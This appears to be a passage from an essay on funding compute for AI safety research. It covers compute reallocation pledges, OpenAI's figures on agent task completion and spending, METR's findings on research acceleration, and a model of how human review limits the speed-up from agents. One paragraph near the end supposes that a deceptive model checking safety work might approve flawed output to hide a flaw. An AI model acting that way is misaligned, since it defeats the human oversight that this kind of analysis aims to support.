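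Reallocation is therefore a strong alternative to new hardware for anyone who can influence a company. IFP wants governments to encourage it, but its researchers aren't sure that the benefits would outweigh the harm if governments did this badly (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). They also don't want a policy that penalises the more cautious labs. A charity has less influence than a government, but it could pay for outside checks on whether companies keep their promises. The Superalignment pledge had no such check, and the public learned of the shortfall from anonymous sources ten months later.

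### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do safety research could eventually use far more compute than human researchers' experiments do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on the work already done by agents that write and run software. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give the agents.

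Success varies greatly by type of task. The next table adds figures from two press accounts of the report: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
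| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Building test environments is a large part of safety research, because researchers need realistic situations in which a model might misbehave. AI agents succeed at this only 29% of the time. They are much better at watching experiments and analysing results. A safety team could already use a lot of AI labour, but mostly after someone has designed the experiment.

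The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million worth over 250 working days, or $876 million worth if they used agents every day of the year. At Dylan Patel's rental prices, $600 million would pay for 40 to 60 megawatts of compute, about 2% to 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. $600 million is a modest amount for OpenAI, but it is nearly a third of all the donations expected for AI safety in 2026.

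The total for a real group of 1,000 would be higher, because a few people use agents much more than the rest. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers used at least $23,000 a day. If 100 of the 1,000 used that much and another 400 used at least the median, the group would spend at least $3.3 million a day, or $815 million over 250 days. If use follows a log-normal distribution, the average is about $11,400 per person a day and the yearly total is $2.8 billion. These totals exclude the compute for experiments.

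Spending is also rising fast. Median spending in October was 62% higher than in September and nearly four times the mid-August figure. A budget based on October's figure could be much too small by the time the money arrives. In its September report, OpenAI lists compute as one of the limits on research progress and expects it to matter more as AI removes other limits.

### How soon the need will grow

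Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered a shortage of chips.

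In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as a reason to expect slower progress. The length of the longest real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts had predicted. Both findings can be true, since a lab may speed up its research a great deal with agents that still fail at most long tasks. In safety research, where an undetected mistake can do great harm, Naam's measure of reliability may better indicate when AI can replace people. If Naam is right, funders have more time to order hardware.

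### Preparing for AI labour

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues that until AI greatly speeds up AI research, a responsible AI developer should spend most of its safety resources on preparation and less on reducing the risks of its present models. The developer should strengthen its security, warn others about the dangers, and get ready to have AI systems do safety research. Clymer reasons that the most serious risks come from later systems, and that by then AI could do far more safety research than people can do now.

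This kind of preparation needs engineers and a moderate amount of compute. It is afterwards, when the AI systems start work, that they need a large amount. A developer can use its own chips for this if it has committed to doing so, but a charity following the same plan would need to reserve compute. Clymer's advice also applies only for a limited time. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has already begun to speed up research substantially, and a developer that is still only preparing may be late.

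The main objection to relying on AI labour is that people have to check its output. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026, in Spanish) reports that some OpenAI researchers complained of low-quality output that needed close review. OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers also credited people with every important idea they named for the company's two latest models.

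Suppose a task would take a person t hours, an agent completes it with probability p, and a person needs v hours to check each attempt. If the person sends failures back until one attempt succeeds, each success takes 1/p attempts on average, and v/p hours of checking. The person then gets through tasks pt/v times as fast as by working alone. For a six-hour task, the results are:

| Time to check one attempt | Speed-up if agents succeed 35% of the time | Speed-up if agents always succeed |
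|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.2 times | 12 times |
| 1 hour | 2.1 times | 6 times |
| 2 hours | 1.05 times | 3 times |

This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, so the figures in the middle column are probably too optimistic. Extra chips can help agents succeed more often, but they can't raise the speed-up above the figure in the last column while a person checks everything.

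AI systems could do some of the checking. But much safety research examines whether those same systems are trustworthy, and a deceptive model might approve bad work to hide a flaw. People would have to check at least a sample of the work, and they would need enough experience to notice subtle errors. A funder who plans to buy AI labour in 2029 should probably start training those people now.

A group can also roughly estimate how much computing power to reserve from the number of people it has to check agents' work. If 1,000 people could each supervise $23,000 worth of agents a day, as OpenAI's heaviest users do, they would use $5.75 billion worth in 250 working days. A group with 50 such people would need about $290 million a year for agents, plus the compute for their experiments. Reserving much more than that would leave chips idle unless checking became faster or the group could rent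 the spare chips to someone else.
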